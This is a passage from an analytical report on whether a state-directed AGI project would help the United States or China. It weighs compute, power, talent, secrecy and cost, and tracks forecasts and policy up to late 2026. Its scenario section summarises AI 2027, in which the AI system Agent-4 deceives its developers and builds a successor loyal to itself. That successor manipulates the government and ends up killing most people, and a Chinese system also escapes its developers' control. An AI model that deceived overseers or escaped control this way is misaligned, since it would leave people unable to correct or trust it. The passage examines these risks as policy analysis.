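| 25% | 2.6 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 | +3.3 months |
| 40% | 1.6 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 | +5.5 months |

The 25 percent row is plausible because if a handful of companies hold most of China's chips, the largest could easily have a fifth or a quarter of them. This is possible even though China's AI industry has several strong competitors, including ByteDance and Alibaba, which Caixin Global (2025) describes as fierce rivals for hardware. American compute would then be more fragmented than Chinese compute, and if both countries pooled theirs, the American lead would grow by about three months. These ratios cover AI chips of every kind, so they can't be compared with IFP's ratio of 16 to one for the leading labs. Some chips also count toward both countries' totals, because Chinese companies rent from American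 clouds.

The United States would gain more if China did nothing in response. Merging only the five American labs would add almost six months by the same formula. That is an upper limit, because the chips are already in use. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and a project that took those chips for research would give up the revenue that pays for new ones. Engineers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, because most of Google's capacity is in processors of its own design.

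China would have more trouble combining its chips. An Epoch AI analysis from 2025 found that China's domestic chips were scattered among many developers and often defective, which makes large training runs much harder. Chinese labs also rent many of their best chips abroad, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations with people in China's AI industry, says that frontier training still relies largely on these chips. Beijing could order its companies to share their rental contracts, but Washington or the host country could still cut off access, and an openly state-run project would be an obvious target.

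### Power and data centres

China also leads in building nuclear power stations. Harris and Harris count 29 of the world's 65 nuclear plants under construction there, and Chessen and Martell cite plans for 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. But the state already directs much of this work. A national project would let Beijing give data centres priority access to electricity, which would help little while chips remain the tighter limit.

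American companies are closer than Chinese ones to running short of power, so the United States has more to gain from government direction in the next few years. The government controls some of the main causes of delay. Harris and Harris recommend that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to exempt secure AI data centres from environmental reviews, although a White House official told them that opponents can challenge such exemptions in court. They also want limits on lawsuits against these projects.

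None of this requires officials to run a lab, although only the government can shorten its own reviews. The same report gives a reason to doubt that officials would build faster than companies. In December 2024, the Department of Energy told the authors that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt of power at a single site within the next couple of years. People installing gas turbines said that three to five gigawatts was possible, and Musk's xAI had already used turbines to get its Memphis data centre running in record time. The authors guess that the officials were considering only low-carbon power.

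### Researchers and secrecy

American labs would probably lose more researchers under state control than Chinese labs would. A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of such labs' researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate, but it is consistent with the large share of top AI researchers who are of Chinese origin. A secret project would have to investigate these people's families and travel, monitor their communications and perhaps inspect their phones. If half of a lab's researchers are foreign-born and one in five of those can't get clearance or won't apply, the lab loses a tenth of its researchers, not counting any Americans who resign.

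Harris and Harris accept a direct trade-off between security and talent. They propose speeding up background checks by using private firms and expanding an existing programme that lets national laboratories employ foreigners. They also want secure sites far from cities, which would mean asking people to leave San Francisco. They expect many of the best researchers to come anyway, because they see the work as a calling. Nobody has tested whether people who could earn tens of millions of dollars elsewhere would make that choice. China would have less trouble with clearances, since its labs recruit mainly at home, and it might be able to hire some of the people an American project turned away.

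Cowen's point about pay applies mainly to outright nationalisation. A federal agency couldn't match the labs' salaries, but a contractor could, and under Aschenbrenner's joint venture the researchers would still work for private employers. The restrictions on foreigners and on daily life would apply under either arrangement.

Secrecy should benefit the United States more, because the leader has more worth stealing. Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that some individual ideas could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. By the formula above, a tenfold gain in efficiency is worth almost 11 months, more than the whole American lead. If ideas like that often leak, better security could matter more than anything else a national project does.

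Theft may not have helped China that much so far. Harris and Harris advise Washington to assume that China knows every algorithmic secret of the American labs, but claims that China has penetrated the labs rest largely on anonymous interviews, which outsiders can't check. IFP's estimates also explain the present gap using only China's shortage of chips and its distillation of American models, which leaves little room for a large gain from stolen secrets. Both estimates are too rough to rule out such a gain, though, and theft could become more valuable as the models improve.

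Better security also doesn't require a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, points out that the government could supply or require strong protection at several companies. One project would have fewer systems to defend, but China would try harder and sooner to break into it.

Secrecy would also have a drawback for China. Its open-weight models have attracted developers around the world, and Fortune (2026) reports that Meta trained its Muse Spark model partly with Alibaba's Qwen. China would lose that influence under a closed national project unless Beijing let companies keep releasing models alongside it.

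### Who would pay

American investors already spend more on AI than a federal project on the scale of Apollo would. Chessen and Martell calculate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. Epoch AI expects world spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3 percent of American GDP. Not all of that money is American, but a programme of Apollo's size would add only about a tenth to the total. If a government takeover frightened investors into cutting spending by more than that, the industry would lose more money than it gained.

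Harris and Harris recognise the problem and suggest that investors receive a share of the profits from any models the project can safely sell, while the government pays for security and oversight. They also want Congress to provide funding that doesn't expire at the end of the year, since budget disputes regularly freeze federal programmes. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend trillions once it is alarmed enough, and he notes that it approved spending of more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks during the Covid crisis. Congress could provide emergency money on that scale, but a project that depends on it can't start until the emergency is obvious.

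State money could make more difference in China, where private investment is much smaller than in the United States. Large Chinese companies do invest heavily, though. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank, reports that Alibaba's investments rose to 126 billion yuan, about €15 billion, in the year to March, mostly for cloud computing and data centres. The Chinese government could raise total investment substantially, but China still couldn't buy the chips that the United States blocks from sale to it.

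### Speed, and the choice between one project and several

Forethought concluded that it is very unclear whether the West would reach AGI sooner with one project than with several. Combined compute would speed up the work, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might respond by centralising too, and could be better at it. Forethought leans against a single project, but mainly because of the power it would give to a few people.

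In a second illustration, a modest slowdown uses up most of the American lead. Suppose an American national project works at 80 percent of the speed that the companies would have managed, while China continues at its usual pace. After two years the project has made 19.2 months of progress instead of 24, losing 4.8 months of a 6.5-month lead. If China also centralised and slowed to 90 percent, the American lead would shrink by only 2.4 months, because the change in the lead depends on the difference between the two countries' speeds.

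Pooling raises compute once, while delay builds up for as long as the project lasts. In the 25 percent row of the pooling table, America gains 3.3 months. An American slowdown of about 14 percent would cancel that gain within two years if China lost no speed. The 80 percent figure is invented, and nobody has measured how much a national project would slow an AI lab. Supporters of a national project need to explain why the slowdown would be smaller than 14 percent, or why the project would finish before the delays added up.

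Even competent American officials might decide slowly, because they have to answer to Congress and the courts, and a secret project has to control who knows what. China's leaders face fewer of these checks, and Harris and Harris think Beijing can concentrate hardware and industry behind a state project more effectively than Washington can. But a government with fewer checks can also act quickly on the wrong priority. When Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200, it put independence from American suppliers ahead of the companies' need for chips.

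Companies can also move resources out of weak projects by renting them to competitors. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic, which had more demand than its chips could meet. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second site. No official had to decide which lab should have the compute. In a national project, the people who chose a failing approach may also control the budget, and admitting the mistake could end their careers.

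China's labs benefit from competition as well. According to Fortune, Alibaba releases models for anyone to modify, while ByteDance keeps most of its own private and relies on popular apps. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and a planner choosing a national champion a few years earlier probably wouldn't have picked it. Beijing would lose this variety if it merged its labs, just as Washington would if it merged American ones. AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of large technology companies, argues in relation to the American industry that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive.

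Government money can also increase the number of approaches to AI being tried. Chessen and Martell argue that companies concentrate too heavily on transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, and that public funding should support alternatives in case China finds a better one. Washington can fund many teams to do this without merging existing companies.

### Putting AI to use

A command economy may help China most in applying AI models once they are built, as the blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He divides the race into compute, models and applications, and thinks America is well ahead in compute and therefore in models. He thinks China is most likely to win in applications, because it is better at advanced manufacturing and the state can push past objections about lost jobs or copyright.

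Alexander describes China's plan as "fast follow". China would accept models one or two years behind America's while it builds up its chip industry and puts AI into factories, robots, drones and weapons. Even with weaker models, China's economy and army could then gain more from AI than America's, if American models mostly answer questions in data centres. He says this account comes mostly from personal conversations, so it is weaker evidence than a government document would be. Recent tests also show a shorter lag than he gives.

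The argument also depends on how far AI advances. If the leader reaches superintelligence while the follower is still installing robots, a lead in applications may matter little, as Alexander says. But if AI improves more gradually, the country that uses it widely could gain more than the country that invents it. State direction would then help China with applications, the part of the race that matters most.

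Government orders don't guarantee useful results, because a factory manager can install software to meet a target and then ignore it. The American government could also do more to spread AI without taking control of the industry. Chessen and Martell suggest advisers for small businesses, modelled on the offices that bring new farming methods to American farmers. Alexander thinks rules on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's 2024 law, could hold America back more than safety rules for the largest developers. That law requires schools, hospitals and other users to check every year whether their systems discriminate. He thinks the paperwork could stop small organisations from using AI.

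### What earlier state projects achieved

The Manhattan Project shows that an American government project can succeed quickly but start very late. Aschenbrenner, who uses it as his model, describes the delays. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but the resulting committee achieved little. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his research. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full effort began that December, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, believed that official slowness delayed the bomb by at least a year, and a delay of that length would exceed the whole American lead in the present AI race.

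Once the Manhattan Project had started, it was good at dropping approaches that failed. It pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once, and in 1944 its scientists abandoned a plutonium design that could not work and reorganised their laboratory around another. So a national project doesn't have to rely on one method if it has the money for alternatives.

Apollo also succeeded, landing astronauts on the Moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy announced the goal. Private contractors built most of the equipment, just as Boeing built the B-29 bomber, which Aschenbrenner notes cost more than the Manhattan Project. These cases support his idea of a government that sets the goal and pays companies to do the work.

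An AGI project would differ from the Manhattan Project and Apollo in ways that make the comparison less encouraging. Everyone could recognise a nuclear explosion or a landing on the Moon, but there is no agreed test for AGI. Neither earlier project had to replace a private industry that was already ahead of the rest of the world. The comparison also leaves out government projects that failed. The Soviet Union had a command economy and lost the race to the Moon, partly because rival design bureaus fought over money and plans. In 1982 Japan's industry ministry launched a ten-year project to build a new generation of computers for AI. It bet on specialised machines for logical reasoning, and ordinary computers soon overtook them.

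High-speed rail is China's clearest success with state direction. The government bought trains and know-how from foreign manufacturers, then built a network that is now longer than those of all other countries combined. It knew what to build because Japan and France had run high-speed trains for decades.

Solar power is a less straightforward example. Chinese companies make more than four-fifths of the world's solar panels, and the state helped them with cheap land and credit. But there were many companies, mostly private, and competition among them pushed prices down. They also built far more factories than the market needed, and many of the companies were losing money by 2024. Solar shows what state support combined with competition can do, and that combination is closer to China's current approach to AI than a single national project would be.

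Advanced chips are the hardest test of government direction and the one closest to AI, and China's record on them is mixed. Despite the growth of domestic chipmakers, Nvidia still had 55 percent of China's AI server market in 2025, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei promises a new processor with almost three times the computing performance of Nvidia's H20, although slow memory could limit it. People in the industry told Asia Society that Huawei's chips are roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Years of state support have produced a large industry that still can't match the best foreign products, and export controls explain part of that gap.

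In China, state direction has worked best when engineers already knew what to build and the main task was to build a lot of it. State direction should therefore help a follower more than a leader. A Chinese project could aim at whatever American labs had just shown to be possible, and the state could supply the power, buildings and money. An American project would have to find the next step itself, and officials have no obvious advantage over competing labs in choosing which ideas to try.

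## How would a government-run race unfold?

A government-run race would probably start with a security scare, such as a major AI cyberattack or the theft of a leading model. Washington would then put its own orders first, bring the leading labs under its direction and restrict who could work there. China would notice, and might respond with theft, a project of its own or sabotage. Eventually a small group of officials and executives would have to decide whether to rely on a system that nobody fully understood, with China perhaps only months behind. By December 2026 the US government had taken some early steps toward such a race but did not direct the AI industry.

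This sequence comes mostly from four texts. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted and recommended an American project in "The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund one that November. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. The following month, Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examined an American national project as one of four possible futures. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built in the near future to escape human control by default. They based their version of the project partly on Aschenbrenner and Amodei, so the accounts are not independent.

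### The alarm and the emergency powers

Aschenbrenner expects officials to act late and then in a rush, as they did with Covid. The trigger could be an AI system that hacks critical infrastructure or helps novices make biological weapons. In *AI 2027*, the government steps in further after China steals OpenBrain's model, and again after a leak to the press reveals that the company's newest system may be working against its developers.

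The commission wanted the government to act before a shock came. It asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the funding for it, so that officials could sign long agreements with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment and services a DX rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before all others, including ordinary military orders.

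A priority rating changes who gets chips first but doesn't increase the supply. If a chipmaker can deliver a million chips a quarter and companies have ordered all of them, a rated order for 400,000 would leave 600,000 for everyone else. Those other customers would stay about five weeks behind schedule unless the chipmaker expanded its output. The American lead would grow only if the government used those chips better than the companies would have.

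Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the rating would give the government priority access to Nvidia's new chips, chips already running in American data centres, the labs' models and electrical transformers. Officials still couldn't seize private property, but Ball thought the proposal came close to command and control and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

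He complained mainly that the commission hardly argued for its recommendation. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report of nearly 800 pages, and the chapter on technology found the United States ahead in many areas. He guessed from the wording that someone had added the recommendation late to test the public's reaction. He also asked whether AGI would give an army a weapon, as the atomic bomb did, or would be more like electricity, which every army needs but nobody would develop through a secret crash programme.

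Ball doubted that bigger models would justify data centres costing $100 billion. Companies are now spending on that scale, which weakens this part of his argument.

The government has several other powers over AI companies, none of which amounts to running them.

| Power | What it allows | Main limit | Use on AI companies by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Pay a company to build something | The company can refuse | Common |
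| Priority ratings | Put federal orders ahead of others | No seizure of property | Proposed in 2024 for an AGI project |
| Export controls | Stop foreigners from using a model | No say over what the company builds next | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Supply-chain blacklist | Cut a company out of defence business | Punishes a refusal but can't compel the work | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Seizure by presidential order | Take over a company | Needs a basis in law | None |

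In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. To nationalise an AI lab, a president would probably need a new law or the company's consent. This may be why Aschenbrenner expects the labs to join more or less willingly.

### Merging the labs and closing the research

Once the government has priority over chips, it has to decide who will use them. Aschenbrenner imagines a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. In *AI 2027*, the companies stay separate for longer. The president considers taking computing power from OpenBrain's American competitors but does so in only one of the two endings, when OpenBrain needs time to make its system safer.

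Merging the labs would raise questions that none of the four texts answers. Ball points out that the labs have different technical approaches to AGI and asks who would choose between them. He also noted in 2024 that the government was trying to break up Google, which he called the world's largest owner of computing power, so including Google in a merger would have conflicted with that effort. Barnett and Scher leave the question of how a central project could absorb other projects, at home and abroad, to further research.

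Secrecy would change who works on the project as well as what they publish. In *AI 2027*, tighter security pushes out some foreign employees, along with people sympathetic to AI safety, whom the company fears could become whistleblowers. Losing the second group would be serious because they are the people most likely to object when the project must decide whether its system is safe to use.

A halt in publication can also alert the rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An AGI project would be harder to hide, because thousands of people follow the leading researchers' work online and satellites can photograph large data centres and power plants. Priority orders for chips would also reveal the project, because other customers would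 ask why their deliveries were late.

### Stealing the weights

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the whole model, which it can't get through distillation. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese agents copy the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027 with help from an insider. OpenBrain's security is good enough to stop criminals but not a determined state, and the company notices the unusual data transfer too late to stop it.

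Copying a model's weights can be quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. Sending that much data takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, the speed of a fast office connection. If the lab limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, it takes about three months, which gives the defenders time to find the leak. A company that serves millions of customers sends out far too much data to set such a limit everywhere. A project without customers could come much closer to doing so, which supports the arguments about security made by Aschenbrenner and by Harris and Harris.

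How much China would gain from stealing a model depends on its chips. Suppose China is seven months behind and steals the best American model. Its lag falls to zero that day, but its developers still have less computing power. If they then progress at 60 percent of the American pace, they are 4.8 months behind a year later. China would also have too few chips to run as many copies of the model as its American owner could. A single theft would therefore close the gap only temporarily, and China would have to keep stealing models to stay level.

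Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb in 1949 closely followed the American design. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas China, if it stole an AI model's weights, would need only enough chips to run them.

Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the copying American investigators have described so far is distillation through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Distillation is far easier than breaking into a protected server, so it is weak evidence of how soon China could steal a frontier model.

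### A Chinese project and the threat of sabotage

In *AI 2027*, China centralises first. In mid-2026 its leaders pool the country's AI companies into a joint effort led by DeepCent and start moving researchers and chips to a secure zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station. About half of China's AI compute soon works for the joint effort. The American government is still leaving OpenBrain largely alone, so China centralises because it is behind, not in response to a government-run American project. Aschenbrenner also expects an all-out Chinese effort once Beijing takes AGI seriously.

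China could build the site. Ball quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought in 2024 that China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and fill it with a million Nvidia chips. Ball saw this as a reason to doubt that the United States would win a command-and-control race.

Actual Chinese AI policy has been much less centralised than in the story. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups and a National Integrated Computing Network to pool resources across public and private data centres, which is a step towards centralisation. But RAND also found that the state had allocated AI chips inefficiently and that private companies drove most of the industry's growth. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls competition among China's AI companies brutal. Beijing would have to end that competition before it could run anything like DeepCent.

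After the theft in *AI 2027*, the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from the internet. Both countries then move forces towards Taiwan. Barnett and Scher consider a more stable version, in which each country slows its AI work because the other threatens to sabotage it. They point out that this needs security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for a rival government to see inside and interfere. A national project would make that balance harder to keep, because it exists partly to shut foreign governments out. Better security would also leave the rival knowing less about how close the project is to finishing.

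### Deciding whether to use the system

The last step in *AI 2027* comes in October 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them but can't prove it. DeepCent is about two months behind. A committee of company executives and government officials has to choose between continuing to use Agent-4 and stopping to investigate.

In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people, and the successor wins the trust of the government and the armed forces. It arranges a false peace with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside experts, proves that Agent-4 has been lying, and replaces it with systems whose reasoning people can read. The United States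 builds a superintelligence that humans control and bargains with the Chinese system, which has escaped its developers' control. Humanity survives, but a small committee holds enormous power.

The length of the lead limits this choice. If an investigation takes three months, stopping for it puts China a month ahead when America's lead is two months, but leaves America four months ahead when its lead is seven. In the story, the dilemma in October is therefore largely a result of the theft in February. A national project that prevented theft would give its leaders more time to be careful, provided they were willing to use it. The committee could still be wrong whether it stops or continues, because evidence of deception in a system this capable may never be conclusive.

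*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, so its two endings show how the decision could go but not how likely each one is. The second ending is not meant as a recommendation.

### What has to go right

Barnett and Scher list seven conditions for an American national project to succeed. It has to stay ahead of other countries and overcome any limits in hardware or software. It has to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists without starting a war. It has to keep control of its systems and turn its technical lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Finally, nobody may use the project to seize power.

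A plan can be risky even if each step is likely to succeed. If the project has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of the seven conditions, given that it has met the earlier ones, it has a 48 percent chance of meeting them all. That chance is 70 percent if each step has a 95 percent chance, and 21 percent if each has an 80 percent chance. These probabilities are invented, and some failures would be much worse than others. A project that never gains a decisive advantage may leave the world much as it was, while loss of control could be permanent.

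A national project would also reduce the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious people. Barnett and Scher rate this risk as low under such a project and high if the government leaves companies alone, because open release would spread dangerous capabilities. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases, and the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime as medium without the project and high with it. These ratings are their own judgements, and they favour an international halt instead. Someone who thinks AI is easier to control than MIRI believes could accept all seven conditions and still support the project.

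### How the forecasts have held up

Most of the important dates are still to come, so late 2026 is a test of the early steps only.

| Text | What its authors expected or wanted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "The Project" (June 2024) | A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | No such project, but the deadline is still ahead |
| The commission (November 2024) | Congress funds a project to reach AGI | Congress hasn't done so |
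| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | China centralises in mid-2026, then steals a model in February 2027 | Chinese companies still compete, and the theft date is still ahead |
| Barnett and Scher (May 2025) | Governments become more involved as AI gains strategic importance | They have, mostly through voluntary or temporary measures |

*AI 2027* estimated the size of the gap well, putting DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, close to what most broad tests found. Its forecast of China's centralisation was its clearest error. This affects the rest of the story because the secure zone protects DeepCent from American sabotage. If centralisation came a year or two late, the sequence of events would stay the same, but if China never merges its companies, an American project would face several Chinese labs rather than one.

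The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has a chapter on China's attempt to control the whole AI supply chain, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia reported that it makes 30 recommendations. One calls for independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure. Another would make exporters of advanced AI chips certify that sales to China don't use up manufacturing capacity that American companies need. None of the recommendations in Radio Free Asia's summary calls for a national AGI project. They would have the government regulate trade and products, a much smaller role than the one the commission proposed in 2024.

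### How far the United States has moved

The federal programme that most resembles a Manhattan Project aims to speed up scientific research with AI. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, an investor newsletter that had long called for a race to superintelligence, quotes the order enthusiastically. The mission brings together national laboratories, universities and AI companies to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and models. The order refers to a race for "global technology dominance", but it doesn't merge the companies or make AGI the goal.

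The government used stronger powers on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Officials were apparently worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from finding software flaws for hackers. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. Two days before the order, Anthropic had itself called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks.

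The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government had therefore imposed, by nationality, something like the staff restrictions that Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* expect later. The limits were temporary, and by November Anthropic had released a newer model, Fable 5.2. But the episode showed that officials can take a leading model off the market within a day, without a new law or publishing their evidence.

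Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. The blacklisting was strong pressure, but the refusal is also evidence against command and control, since a company under state direction could not have refused.

After these confrontations, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29 on stronger internal controls and outside audits. Trump told them that America had "a very big lead", according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, and he has rejected calls for new regulation. Five days after the signing, he created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump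 names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

The Force has less power than its name suggests. Its charter leaves industry mainly responsible for managing AI risks and limits the Force to making proposals under existing authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) notes that the Force is not an AI research laboratory. Its main task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. Counting from the Force's creation on October 4, the report is due by February 1, 2027. The Force can continue after that or pass its work to an agency.

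RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force, at its first meeting in mid-October, asked the president's science advisers to study attacks on computer systems and infrastructure, biological threats, and the control of AI models. It also reports that Clayton described a plan for making sure companies carry out the accord. Under its charter, the Force will consider whether the law should require labs to report security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Democrats in Congress objected that a task force is no substitute for enforceable rules.

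In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI cases and serve as the department's link to the Force. Its purpose, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), is to punish misuse and protect American technology. This work would help a national project defend its secrets, but it gives prosecutors no say in what companies build.

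### Is this command and control?

It isn't. No measure so far meets all three parts of the definition.

| Measure | Sets companies' goals? | Allocates their compute? | Directs their work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Only for joint science projects | No | Only for joint science projects |
| Anthropic directive | No | No | No, but it blocked access to finished models |
| White House accord | No | No | No, the promises are voluntary |
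| Super Intelligence Force | No | No | No, it studies and recommends |

The government has acquired something closer to a veto. It can shut off a model, punish a company that refuses military work and press executives in private. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of private pressure at Nvidia, the world's leading AI chipmaker. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to take him back without using any formal power over the company.

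Chip policy also shows that Washington is far from running an all-out race, since a government gathering every available chip for its own project would hardly have approved large sales to China. Lau and colleagues write that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including Tencent and Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped its H200 shipments to China.

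Congress may now push for firmer rules. Democrats won both chambers in November, and members of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. A group of business leaders wants the government to be able to stop companies from deploying models that pose catastrophic risks. These measures would give officials more ways to stop a company, but companies would still choose what to build.

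A rated order for chips on behalf of a federal AGI programme would be a much bigger change. If OpenAI or Google had to wait for chips because officials had sent them to another team, the government would be allocating compute. The administration has announced nothing that goes that far, but the law on priority orders already exists, and a serious enough incident could persuade a president to use it.

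## Is China racing for AGI, and would an American project make it start?

China's government is probably not trying to build AGI before the United States does. Its plans focus on spreading AI through the economy, and outsiders have found no Chinese AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, however, and Beijing wants them to catch up with their American rivals. An American national project might push Beijing into a race for AGI, but the direct evidence is weak, and the argument relies mainly on history and on reasoning about how rival states behave.

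### What Beijing has asked for

China's main AI policy is AI Plus, a programme to put existing AI to work in factories, farms, hospitals, schools and government offices. Beijing wants AI built into the whole of society by 2035, according to a Newsweek report relayed by the Bulgarian news site Vesti. The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* repeats a claim that more than 80 percent of major Chinese industries have adopted AI. A factory with one chatbot could count as an adopter, so the figure is better evidence of what officials want to measure than of how much work AI does.

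This priority reflects practical needs that China can meet without AGI. Its population is shrinking and ageing, so it needs machines to replace retiring workers. The Greek site Enikos, citing the New York Times, describes plans for patients in poor rural areas to consult digital versions of big-city specialists.

Xi set out the same priorities on July 17, 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he proposed open cooperation on AI, human control over it, respect for different cultures, and a larger role for the United Nations. He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places and help with weather warnings, and he praised AI Plus. None of the four proposals makes AGI a goal. But a speech to foreign guests is also diplomacy, and Xi used this one to criticise countries that "overstretch" national security,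 an apparent reference to American chip controls.

Documents written for a Chinese audience are better evidence. In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke examined several of them. They pointed to the Communist Party's 2024 resolution on reform, which led to a law giving private companies stronger protection. A government preparing to take over its AI companies would have little reason to pass such a law. They also found that most influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that the top leaders had not made it a national target.

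The party may also have a political reason to hesitate. Halter (2026) writes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that the party's main worry about AI is losing control of politics. A superintelligence that officials could not control would threaten the party even if it were Chinese.

Beijing's priorities may also reflect the resources available to China. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to constraints on the industry as well as to government policy. If China is not pursuing AGI harder mainly because it lacks chips, it could do so once the shortage ends.

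### Companies with larger ambitions

Chinese AI companies are more openly interested in AGI than the government is. Several, including Zhipu (Z.AI), have named AGI as their goal, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. In July 2026 Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was only a first step and superintelligence was the final aim.

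In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but have thought less about superintelligence. That matters because people who expect AGI to be a very useful product have less reason to fear coming second than people who expect it to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage.

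A company's goal is not a national goal, although the Chinese state can quickly bring the two closer by lending a company money, giving it access to chips or ordering it to change direction. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate, since talk of AGI attracts investors and researchers in Beijing as it does in San Francisco.

The government shows signs of interest in AGI too. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, called for attention to AGI in April 2023. The plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions exploring "development paths" towards it, as Kumari reports in *Beyond AI*. But the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious idea. The plan also lists AI alongside chips, quantum technology, biotechnology and nuclear fusion, so AGI is only one of many technologies it covers.

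### Does the money amount to a Manhattan Project?

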